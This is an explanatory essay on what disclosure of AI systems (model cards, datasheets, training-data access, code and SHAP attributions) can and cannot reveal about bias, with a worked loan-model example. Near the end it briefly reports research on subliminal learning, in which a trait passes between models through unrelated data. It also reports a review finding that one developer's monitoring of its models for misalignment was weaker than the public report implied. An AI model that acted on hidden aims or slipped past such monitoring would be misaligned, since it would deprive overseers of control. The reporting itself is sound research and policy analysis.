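# What transparency and disclosure of AI systems can and cannot reveal about bias and harm

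## What transparency, bias and harm mean, and how disclosure is supposed to reveal them

Companies and governments that build or use AI systems often publish information about them, such as descriptions of the training data, program code, test results and reasons for individual decisions. The law requires some of this disclosure, and the rest is voluntary. It is partly meant to help outsiders judge whether a system is biased or causes harm. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists have disagreed for years about how well it can do this, and some of the disagreement is about what "transparency", "bias" and "harm" mean.

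Suppose a lender screens loan applications with a machine-learning model and publishes everything it has on the model: the code, the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its output), the past loans it was trained on, the lender's own test results, and the reasons given to refused applicants. A reader of these files finds that the model approves 60 per cent of applicants from one ethnic group and 45 per cent from another. Ethnicity is not among the inputs, but postcode is, and it may serve as a *proxy*, an input that carries information about an attribute the model is not given. Even with all this information, the reader cannot tell whether the model is fair. She does not know why the gap exists, whether next year's applicants will resemble those in the tests, whether the people refused would have repaid, or how large a gap would be wrong. She also does not know whom she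 could ask to change the model.

### Disclosure and transparency

*Disclosure* is the release of information about an AI system by those who build or use it, to the public or to a chosen party such as a regulator. *Transparency* means that the people who need to understand a system can do so. Disclosure is one way to achieve transparency, but it can fail. The lender has disclosed a great deal, yet its applicants may understand its system no better.

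Students of government drew this line before anyone applied it to AI. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, take it from David Heald, who separates nominal transparency, where the information is merely out, from effective transparency, where its audience can process and use it. An organisation can even create opacity by disclosing, if it releases so much material that nobody can find the items of interest. Whatever nobody can understand about a system even after its owner has disclosed the code, weights, data or explanations is *residual opacity*. (Jenna Burrell, who wrote an early account of the subject, separates deliberate secrecy from the opacity that comes from readers' lack of skill or from machine learning itself.)

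Disclosure also comes in degrees. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) distinguishes three audiences: the people about whom a system decides, the public at large, and the developer's competitors. The same fact can be useful to one audience and risky to share with another, so Cofone and Strandburg think it is better to ask what a lender should disclose, to whom and when, than whether it should disclose.

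### What there is to disclose

The most familiar item of disclosure is the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a trained model (one to two pages in the original proposal). *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) lists nine parts: model details, intended use, factors that may change performance (such as groups of people, cameras and other instruments, and lighting or other surroundings), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The important part for bias is the results, which the card should break down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex together.

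"Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses the example of a detector of smiles in photographs of celebrities. When the detector labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than when it labelled anyone else. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women. The card's caveats include the lack of labels for race or skin type in the test data, although earlier work had found unequal errors across those groups.

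A *datasheet* is the corresponding document for a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. Its questions range from why the data was collected to how it is maintained. They include who paid for the dataset, whether it is a sample and of what, which subpopulations it identifies, and whether the people in it consented and can withdraw. The team worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want software to answer them, because they hoped that writing a datasheet would make the dataset's creators think. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), the datasheet and model card proposals each have more than 2,000 citations, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, has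 adopted model cards.

A document of this kind can describe what the developer intended, tested and knew, but it doesn't prove any of it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to prevent misleading cards. Gebru and colleagues likewise ruled out using a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

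Training data can show what a model learned from, which in the loan case is whom the lender's staff approved in the past and on what terms. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptions of data from access to it. An outsider with access may be able to ask only whether a given document is in the dataset, or may see a sample or receive the whole dataset. The difference between description and access matters because outsiders can rarely check a description by querying the finished model. For example, no set of queries will reveal whether the people in the data consented.

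Code and weights can show what procedure produced an output, but code reveals less when the system uses machine learning. An ordinary program's source code contains the decision rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that a learned model's code contains only the method of learning, while the rule emerges from the data. The weights contain that rule as a large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can at least run the model on inputs they choose.

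An explanation of a single decision covers only why one applicant got a particular result. US fair credit law already requires lenders to tell people something about why they were refused. Such a notice can help an applicant correct an error in her file, but she cannot learn from it whether the model treats her group differently. Kroll and colleagues observe that this is because nondiscrimination is a property of a rule and can be seen only across many individuals.

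Test results cover many individuals and show how a system behaves on the inputs that the tester chose. A *bias audit* is a check for group differences by someone other than the team that built the system. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have, at a minimum, black-box access, which lets them submit any query and see the output but not the system's workings. Such queries provide evidence about the system itself, which a description cannot, but an auditor cannot learn from them what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

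The last kind of disclosure is records of real outcomes, which show whom the lender refused, who repaid and who complained. These records bear most directly on harm, but even a full set can't show whether the people refused would have repaid, because the lender never finds out.

### Bias, unfairness and harm

*Bias*, in the descriptive sense, is a systematic difference in a system's outputs associated with some attribute, whether or not it is wrong. The gap between 60 and 45 per cent is an example, and anyone with the lender's files can confirm it. *Unfairness* is a bias that is wrong by some stated moral or legal standard. *Harm* is a setback to people's interests, such as a lost opportunity, a demeaning portrayal or worse service.

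Judging whether a bias is unfair requires an *evaluative standard*, a rule for deciding which measured differences or effects are unacceptable. If the rule is that a lender must approve every group at the same rate, a model that approves groups at different rates is unfair. If the rule is that people equally likely to repay must have equal chances of approval, the same model may be fair or unfair, and the approval rates alone cannot settle which. People affected differently by a system may also prefer different standards. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the operators of a surveillance system may care most that it misses few of the people they are looking for, while the people under surveillance may care most that it raises few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues advise developers to publish all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritize, which is sensible but does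 not resolve the disagreement.

Cofone and Strandburg build the distinction into a legal procedure, in which a strong disparity between groups, or a lopsided pattern of errors, creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure but does not prove illegal discrimination. The decision-maker then has to explain and justify the pattern. A difference in rates alone can justify little more than this further scrutiny.

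Bias and harm can also occur separately, so looking only for differences between groups does not show whether a system is harmful. A model that wrongly refuses one in five good borrowers in every group has no group bias, but it harms many people. The smile detector's trouble with older men is a clear bias, but it would hurt hardly anyone in an application that picks out cheerful holiday pictures. A lender could also close its approval gap by lending to people who then default, leaving some of them worse off than if it had turned them away.

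### The six assumptions

Disclosure is supposed to let the public evaluate an AI system ethically. The owner publishes information about the system, and the public uses it to see how the system treats people and to judge that treatment. Stated in full, this seemingly short argument relies on six assumptions.

1. *The published record is accurate and contains what matters.* The lender's figures are true, and it has not left out the test that went badly.
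2. *Readers can understand the record well enough to trace a bias.* Someone can get from the weights and the data to the reason for the gap, for instance that postcode stands in for ethnicity.
3. *What tests show holds in use.* The model treats real applicants as it treated the ones in the test set, and goes on doing so after the next update.
4. *The reporting categories catch the biases and harms that occur.* If the model disadvantages older women in particular, a table by sex and another by age may both look fine.
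5. *There is a standard by which to judge.* The reader has some rule that tells her whether 15 percentage points is too much.
6. *Someone reads, judges and can act.* A regulator, a court, a journalist or a customer takes the trouble, and the lender has to respond.

Not every verdict needs all six conditions. To establish that the model has a descriptive bias, the reader needs an accurate record and categories that happen to capture the gap. Establishing that it has none is much harder, because the categories must be able to capture any gap. A verdict of unfairness also requires a standard of fairness. For the verdict to help the applicants, the results must hold for them and someone must have the power to act.

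Shen and colleagues find three gaps in current law on training data. Lawmakers ask for disclosures that do not match their stated goals, and nobody checks that the disclosures are true. These two gaps undermine the assumption that the record is accurate and relevant. The third gap is that developers may comply in full without changing what they do, which undermines the assumption that someone acts.

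### The attack on the ideal of transparency

The classic criticism of transparency as an ideal is *Seeing without knowing*, an article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford published in *New Media & Society*, online in 2016 and in print in 2018. It describes the reasoning behind calls for openness, which is that observing a system yields knowledge of how it works, and that this knowledge makes it possible to govern the system. Ananny and Crawford trace this reasoning to older ideas about science and technology and doubt every step of it. They ask whether anyone can really open the "black box" and whether opening it would be enough. Crawford also helped write the proposal for datasheets, so the article's target is the ideal of transparency rather than the practice of disclosure.

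The article lists ten limits of transparency, most of which fall under one of the six assumptions. Three of the limits concern the record. An organisation can use disclosure to hide important information by burying it under unimportant information. Disclosure can also do harm, for example by exposing private facts about vulnerable people, so a complete record is not always desirable. Finally, the debate tends to present a false choice between total secrecy and total openness. Cofone and Strandburg, who want more disclosure, also criticise this false choice.

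Another three limits of transparency concern understanding. Transparency can prioritize seeing a system over understanding it. Some systems are too complex for even their builders to explain. Professionals also choose what to show the public, and they have an interest in remaining the only people who can interpret the system.

A disclosure describes a system at one moment, so its results may no longer hold in use after the system changes. Kroll and colleagues give the extreme case of "online" learning systems, which update their decision rule after every query, so any account of the rule is out of date as soon as it appears.

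The remaining three concern what happens after publication. Exposure may have no effect on an organisation powerful enough to ignore it. The ideal of transparency assumes that individuals will look up the information, weigh it and act on it, which leaves the work to the people with the least time and expertise. Openness also does not reliably produce trust. Later writers have relied on these three most. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, cites the article for the point that organisations often continue bad practices unless public pressure or government scrutiny forces them to change. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) adds that openness about a model, without real understanding or effect, can give people a false sense of power.

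The ten limits barely address two assumptions, one about the categories in which a developer reports its results and the other about the standard by which a reader should judge them. Objections to these assumptions come from other work, on classification and on the mathematics of fairness, and could still apply if someone found a way around all ten limits.

The article's argument is conceptual. Most of the limits it describes are effects transparency can have or ways it can fail, which is enough to refute the claim that seeing a system guarantees control of it. The article doesn't show how often seeing a system fails to lead to control of it, or for which systems and readers. Only experiments, audits and the record of actual disclosure laws can show that.

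### What the defenders answer

Defenders of disclosure accept most of this but think little follows from it, because disclosure may be necessary even if it is not enough on its own. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports two common reasons for thinking it necessary: regulators cannot govern systems they know nothing about, and applicants need information to bring a discrimination case. For example, a borrower who was refused a loan and has never seen the approval rates has little evidence to put before a court.

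Cofone and Strandburg add an argument about incentives. A lender that must obey anti-discrimination law acts, in that respect, on the public's behalf, but the public sees only its decisions and not the choices behind them. Disclosure exposes the lender to lawsuits, embarrassment and rivals who learn its methods, while much of the benefit goes to other people. A lender left to itself will therefore disclose too little, and it has reason to exaggerate its excuses for not disclosing more.

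One such excuse is that nobody can understand the model anyway. But the lender chose the model, and a more explainable one often performs nearly as well. Even if the model is opaque, the lender can publish the model's objective, training data and error rates for each group. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, goes further and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

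Another excuse for secrecy is that people would game a system they understood. Kroll and colleagues take this concern seriously. They argue that borrowers who knew a scoring formula would have reason to adjust whatever inputs they could, making the score a less accurate measure of their risk. Cofone and Strandburg answer that some of this adjusting is welcome, since a person who improves her financial habits to raise her score also becomes a better borrower. They add that disclosing error rates by group would not help anyone game the score.

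This is a good defence of the claim that more disclosure is possible and worth having, but it is weaker on what disclosure leads to. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that they assume, for the purposes of their argument, that disclosure to the public or to an oversight body leads to accountability, and that securing this result is a complex problem of its own. Three of the ten limits are reasons to doubt that assumption.

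Kroll and colleagues disagree with both camps. They make the much-cited claim that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. It is not sufficient partly because, as noted above, the code of a learning system does not contain the rule, and the system may change. They add that if a procedure involves chance, as a lottery does, an insider can fix the result without inspection of the code exposing it. Also, a person who has read a lender's rule may still wonder whether the lender applied it in her case.

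A lender can prove that it follows its decision rule without disclosing the rule, by using cryptography. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to the rule, which works like a sealed envelope in that outsiders cannot read the rule and the lender can no longer change it. After each decision, the lender supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that lets a checker verify that the committed rule, applied to this applicant's data, gives the announced result, without revealing the rule or the data. This shows what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the lender fixed its rules in advance and applied them consistently. The same methods can show that a rule does not use a particular attribute, such as race.

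They note that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one. A lender could prove that it fixed a rule in advance, applied it to every applicant and left out any mention of race, even if the rule refused everyone in certain postcodes. They also describe techniques for building nondiscrimination into a system. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that no such technique can guarantee the absence of bias, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from the code. Kim concluded that auditing for discrimination has to remain part of the strategy.

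The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The claim that disclosure is unnecessary holds for source code and for checking whether a decision-maker followed its own rule. But the loan applicants are asking whether the rule treats their group worse than others, and whether that is wrong. For that, somebody has to see results for many people, sorted by group, whether or not anyone sees the code.

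## What published documents and training data show

The argument from disclosure assumes that the published record is accurate and contains what matters. Researchers have measured in some detail what the companies building the largest AI models publish. They know much less about whether it is accurate, because checking a company's statements usually requires access that the company has not given.

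### What AI companies release

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The companies make *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which many other products run. This is the third edition of the index, which is produced by a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Seven companies wrote reports on their own flagship model. For the other six, the team searched public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

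Even so, the average transparency score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and that the company released no technical report for Llama 4. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each.

The 18-point fall in the average is a poor measure of how much more secretive the industry became, because both the test and the group of companies changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones, and they deliberately made several stricter. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Those four averaged about 22 points, while the nine companies that also had a score from the year before averaged 49. Some companies have certainly become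 more guarded, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports on its website that only 30 per cent of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent.

A company earns a point on the index by releasing a piece of information, whatever the information is. A developer that tests its model for racial bias and publishes the result earns the same point whether it found a lot of bias or none. A developer that publishes no documents earns no points, even if its model is perfectly fair. On some indicators, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

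None of the 100 indicators has bias or fairness in its name. Earlier editions covered unintentional harms, such as bias, and malicious uses, such as disinformation. The 2025 edition merged these into a single group of indicators on "risks", so a company can apparently earn the points even if it leaves bias off its list of risks. Several indicators are still relevant to bias or harm, but the results for them are mostly poor.

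| What the company has to publish | Companies that do so, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, run before release and published with the model | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts with which outsiders can repeat the risk tests | 1 |
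| A description of the training data detailed enough to replicate it | 1 |
| Third-party access to the training data | 1 |
| The overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

IBM is the one company in each of the three rows near the bottom. Other relevant indicators cover the languages in the training text, the pay and protection of the people who produce data, reports of misuse, and user complaints.

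Twelve of the 13 companies publish tests of what their model can do, but only four publish tests of its risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability results help sell a model, while reported risks could help someone sue. If they are right, bad news is more likely than good news to be missing from the record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that the most advanced models rarely come with results on responsible-AI benchmarks, and that the standardized data needed to track progress on fairness does not exist.

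Companies are most secretive about training data. Five of the index's indicators cover basic properties of the data, such as its size and languages, and eight companies score zero on all five. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to withhold this information, but IBM earned every available point on data, which shows that a company can disclose this much. Developers that release their models' weights are not reliably more transparent. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights but score in the bottom half of the index.

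Information that a company has published can still be hard to find. For the six companies that submitted no report, the AI agent found relevant material that the human experts had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and it missed material that they had found on eight. The experts had spent weeks looking, so a borrower or a journalist would presumably miss far more.

### How much access it takes to trace a bias to the data

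The secrecy about training data matters for bias because a model may learn a prejudice from its training text. Suppose a bank uses a language model to summarise loan applications, and the summaries are less favourable when the applicant has a name common in one ethnic group. An outsider suspects that the training text is the cause. Shen and colleagues' distinction between describing data and giving access to it helps to show how far she can test that suspicion.

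*Dataset information* covers where the text came from, how much there is, whether it includes personal or synthetic data, and how the developer cleaned it. *Supply-chain information* covers how the developer obtained the data, including consent, licences, vendors and the people who labelled it. An outsider can use both to check whether the developer claims to have drawn on varied sources. She might notice, for example, that nearly all the text comes from one country, but she cannot see how the text portrays people.

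*Membership access*, the ability to ask whether a given document is in the dataset, can help an author find out whether a developer copied her book. It is much less useful for finding bias, because an outsider has to guess which documents might have caused it.

Shen and colleagues conclude that judging whether training data is representative requires at least *subset access*, in the form of a sufficiently large random sample. A handful of examples chosen by the developer is not enough. The sample size needed depends on how rare the relevant text is. If one document in 10,000 mentions a particular ethnic group, a random sample of 100,000 documents will contain about ten such mentions, too few for a researcher to learn much about their tone. A sample of ten million would contain about a thousand. *Full access* removes the sampling problem and also lets the researcher search for very rare material.

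Suppose an outsider gets full access to the training data and finds that a group appears mostly in crime reports. She has found a plausible cause of bias, but she has not shown that the data produced it. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. For instance, a developer can correct for a lopsided dataset by giving extra weight during training to text that represents a minority. No current transparency rule requires the developer to disclose this if it is done through the design of the training algorithm. The outsider has to test the model to find out whether it is biased. The data can then help her work out why and suggest a remedy.

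### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover details such as the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, any personal or copyrighted material, how the data were processed, and the use of synthetic data. The law does not give anyone access to the training documents themselves, and it would not apply to an ordinary credit-scoring model because such a model is not generative.

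Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between goals and disclosures the *specification gap*. Supporters of the bill were concerned about bias. A legislative judiciary committee expected data transparency to help reduce it, and the California Labor Federation worried about prejudiced data in tools for hiring and evaluating workers. Opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and vague definitions. As the bill moved through the legislature, lawmakers softened its requirements, replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and exact counts with general ranges. They also narrowed the bill to generative AI.

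Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, using a template from the European Commission, and the Act provides for fines from 2 August 2026. This summary, too, only describes the data. For high-risk systems, the Act sets a stricter standard on a later timetable, requiring developers to use data that is "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, but it doesn't give the public a right to inspect that data. Neither law, then, gives the outsider in the example the random sample she needs.

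Among the first statements under AB 2013, OpenAI's lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which would fit most of its competitors. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, in which it acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's statement was the most detailed of the three. Shen and colleagues judge that none contains enough to change how companies train their models. xAI sued in federal court to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to reveal trade secrets. xAI also argued that the statute never explains what consumers would do with the information, and its critics largely agree with it on this point.

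### Who checks that a disclosure is true

Stricter disclosure rules would not close the *enforcement gap*, the lack of anyone to check what companies write. Nutrition labels, which campaigners for AI disclosure often cite as a model, have been weakly enforced in the United States. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that the labels on 48 per cent of products misstated the vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

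Those agencies employ many scientists, and a laboratory can measure vitamin C. Training data is harder to verify, and few officials have the expertise. An inspector has to establish both that the developer trained on the files it disclosed and that it did not train on anything else. Some statistical tools can help her check the disclosed files, such as testing whether the model assigns a higher probability to their text than to similar text from elsewhere. Ruling out other data is very difficult, because she has to know what undisclosed material to test for. The model's output can also mislead her, since a model can retain a passage without ever reproducing it and can complete a passage word for word even if it never appeared in the training data.

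AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and does not mention audits. Enforcement will probably fall to California's attorney general under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Individuals can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money. A developer that discloses fully may give evidence to someone with a much larger copyright claim against it, so risking the penalty can be cheaper. The EU has stronger penalties, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency rules.

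Even a correct disclosure may change nothing, a problem called the *impact gap*. After US law made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed sesame, because a company is less likely to pay a penalty for declaring too much than too little. A model developer could similarly satisfy a disclosure law without changing its data, by listing thousands of sources or writing "publicly available online content". Customers who dislike the data may also have no alternative if every good model is trained on most of the internet. It is also unclear whether New York City's requirement that employers publish bias audits of hiring software changes anything.

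### What outsiders found when the data was open

The best evidence that access to data can expose harm comes from LAION, a German non-profit that published enormous lists of links to images on the web, with their captions. Companies and academics used the lists to train image generators. Anyone could download the lists and search them.

In *Multimodal Datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined a version of the LAION dataset with 400 million images and found pornography, depictions of rape, racist slurs and demeaning stereotypes. Some of this was bias as well as harm, because innocuous search terms related to women, including some for women of particular ethnic groups, brought up sexual images. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared images from a version with more than five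 billion links against digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. He identified more than 3,000 suspected entries, and child-protection organisations confirmed many of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in 2024 released a new version with more than 2,000 links removed.

A summary of the kind California and the EU require could not have led to either discovery. Thiel needed the whole list, because three thousand entries among five billion is fewer than one in a million, and even a large random sample would probably have missed them. Circulating the images already harms the children in them, so the finding also didn't depend on what any model did with the images.

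LAION's openness led to bad publicity and a recall. Companies that gathered their images from the same web but kept them private faced no comparable search, so outsiders cannot tell whether their data is cleaner. As long as disclosure is voluntary, this difference in scrutiny gives developers another reason to keep their data private.

### Why the data does not settle how a model behaves

The LAION researchers could recognise the harmful material. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a dataset can also pass on a trait that no reader would find in it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

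*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then produces something unrelated, such as continuations of the number sequence 845, 778, 982. The researchers *fine-tune* (continue training) a second model, the student, on this output. Although the numbers contain no mention of cats, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

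Cloud and colleagues obtained the effect when teacher and student started from the same underlying model or closely related ones, and it generally disappeared when they paired unrelated models. It appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and they also showed it in a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Another team reproduced it in one of Google's small Gemma models. The cat experiment involved a harmless preference and does not establish that prejudice against a group of people would pass from teacher to student in the same way, though it might.

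The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is. It attributes subliminal learning to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a low-compute method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is correct, subliminal learning may be a minor worry for developers who train all of a model's weights. But predicting a model's behaviour would still require knowing the training method as well as the data, because the same list of numbers would transmit a love of cats under one method and not under another. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on models with open weights.

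An outsider looking for the source of a bias should ask which model generated any synthetic data, as well as what the data contains. AB 2013 requires developers to describe their use of synthetic data, but only in summary. In the 2025 index, seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models their flagship model derives from.

### A public report and its private version

Outsiders can rarely test whether a company's published account leaves a fair impression, because they would also need to see the unpublished account. A recent exception concerns *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rather than bias. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, read the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August with some passages removed. The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment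 in Anthropic's models as low, based partly on how the company monitors the models when its own staff use them.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

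This is one report from one company, and METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have noticed anything that was also missing from that document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's check.

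METR obtained much wider access for its next two publications, in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This time Anthropic used its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers.

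METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the assessment have to take much of the argument on trust, but unlike readers of an ordinary model card, they know roughly how much is missing.

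## What stays hidden when code, weights and explanations are open

The second assumption is that readers can understand the record well enough to trace a bias. Suppose the lender has published true and complete files, including the code, the weights and an explanation for every refusal. A skilled reader may still be unable to say why the model approves fewer people from one ethnic group.

### Why a published system can stay opaque

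Publishing the files removes only secrecy, one of the three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell described in 2016. An applicant who cannot read code still cannot understand them herself, although she can ask someone who can.

The expert she asks then has to interpret the calculation itself, which may not resemble human reasoning. Training adjusts all of a model's weights together to make its predictions more accurate, and no single weight has to represent an idea that a loan officer would recognise. The expert can repeat the arithmetic for any applicant and get exactly the lender's answer without learning whether postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity. This is residual opacity. It depends partly on the expert's tools, so better tools can reduce it.

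How much openness reveals about a loan model also depends on what a person wants to know. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others, and each would expose a different fault in the loan model.

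Someone who knew the model's rule could see that it marks people down for living in certain postcodes, but readers usually don't know the rule when the model is a neural network. Creel points out that readers can trace how every neuron in a small network responds to an input and still not know why the network gets the answer right, or how much each neuron contributed.

Knowing how the code works would expose a programming error, such as one that treats weekly wages as monthly and so underrates everyone paid by the week. Such errors can survive for a long time in popular software. Creel describes how cosmologists on a dark energy survey found coding errors unknown to their field by running the same model in two standard packages and comparing the results.

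Detecting faulty data requires knowledge of the program's actual run, including how the data was collected. In Creel's example, software predicts re-offending from a defendant's past arrests. If the police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, the predictions will reflect that difference, and nobody can discover this from the algorithm or the code. A loan model would have the same problem if the lender's branches had recorded late payments more strictly in some districts than in others.

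The history of the data is probably the most useful thing to know about a biased loan model, and the code is probably the least useful. A reader can show that approval rates differ between groups without either, by counting approvals in each group. She needs to understand the system to find the cause and judge whether the lender could remove it.

### How an explanation scores the inputs

Few people can read a model directly, so lenders and auditors often use software that summarises why a model gave a result. The most common kind is *feature attribution*, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the result. LIME does this by running the model on inputs similar to the applicant's and fitting a simple formula to the outputs. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

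A small loan model can show how SHAP works. It has two inputs, income and postcode, and gives each applicant a score out of 100. The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more.

| | Northern postcode | Southern postcode |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90 | 40 |
| Low income | 50 | 40 |

Suppose the four types of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 55. A woman with a high income and a southern postcode scores 40, and the lender refuses her. SHAP divides the 15-point shortfall between her two inputs. It starts from the average, adds her inputs one at a time, and records how the expected score changes.

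If income comes first, the expected score rises from 55 to 65, the average for people with high incomes. Adding her postcode then lowers it from 65 to 40. If postcode comes first, the expected score falls from 55 to 40, and adding her income makes no difference, because a high income doesn't raise anyone's score in the south. SHAP averages each feature's effect across the two orders.

| Order | Income | Postcode |
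|---|---|---|
| Income first | +10 | −25 |
| Postcode first | 0 | −15 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | +5 | −20 |

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, give the general formula. For a model with n inputs, the score of input j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when j is also known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. A model with 20 inputs has more than 500,000 such sets for each input, so software often estimates the scores instead of calculating them in full.

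The refused applicant learns that her postcode took 20 points off her score and her income added five. This explanation is true, but it doesn't include ethnicity because ethnicity is not an input. Suppose that one ethnic group makes up a third of the applicants, and that 60 per cent of its members live in the north, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. The lender approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so it approves 60 per cent of that group and 45 per cent of everyone else, which is the gap that the reader of the lender's files wanted to explain.

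If half of each group lived in the north instead, both approval rates would be 50 per cent and there would be no gap. But the model would be the same and the four types of applicant would still be equally common, so every SHAP score would be unchanged. A reader could not tell from the scores alone which situation she was looking at. She would have to know where the members of each group live, which is not in the model.

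The explanation is still useful to a reader who knows that postcodes often act as proxies, because it shows her where to look. It would help her less if the proxy were something she had no reason to suspect, such as how an applicant plays a computer game, which some hiring tools measure.

Anyone can read the model in this example, which has four scores, so opacity is not the problem. This matters for the popular proposal to replace complex models with simple ones. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) favour simple models because readable weights make unfairness easier to detect and reduce. That seems right, but someone reading the weights would still need information about the applicants.

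### What attributions can get wrong

The attribution in the loan example was accurate but incomplete. A more basic problem is that two models can produce the same attribution for an applicant even though they would respond in opposite ways to a change in her data. Suppose a model's only input is savings, the average score is 50 and an applicant scores 70, so her savings get a SHAP score of +20. Saving a little more would raise her score in one such model and lower it in another, perhaps because the second learned something odd about people with slightly more money. Her savings get +20 in both models because SHAP compares her with the average applicant, not with someone who has saved slightly more.

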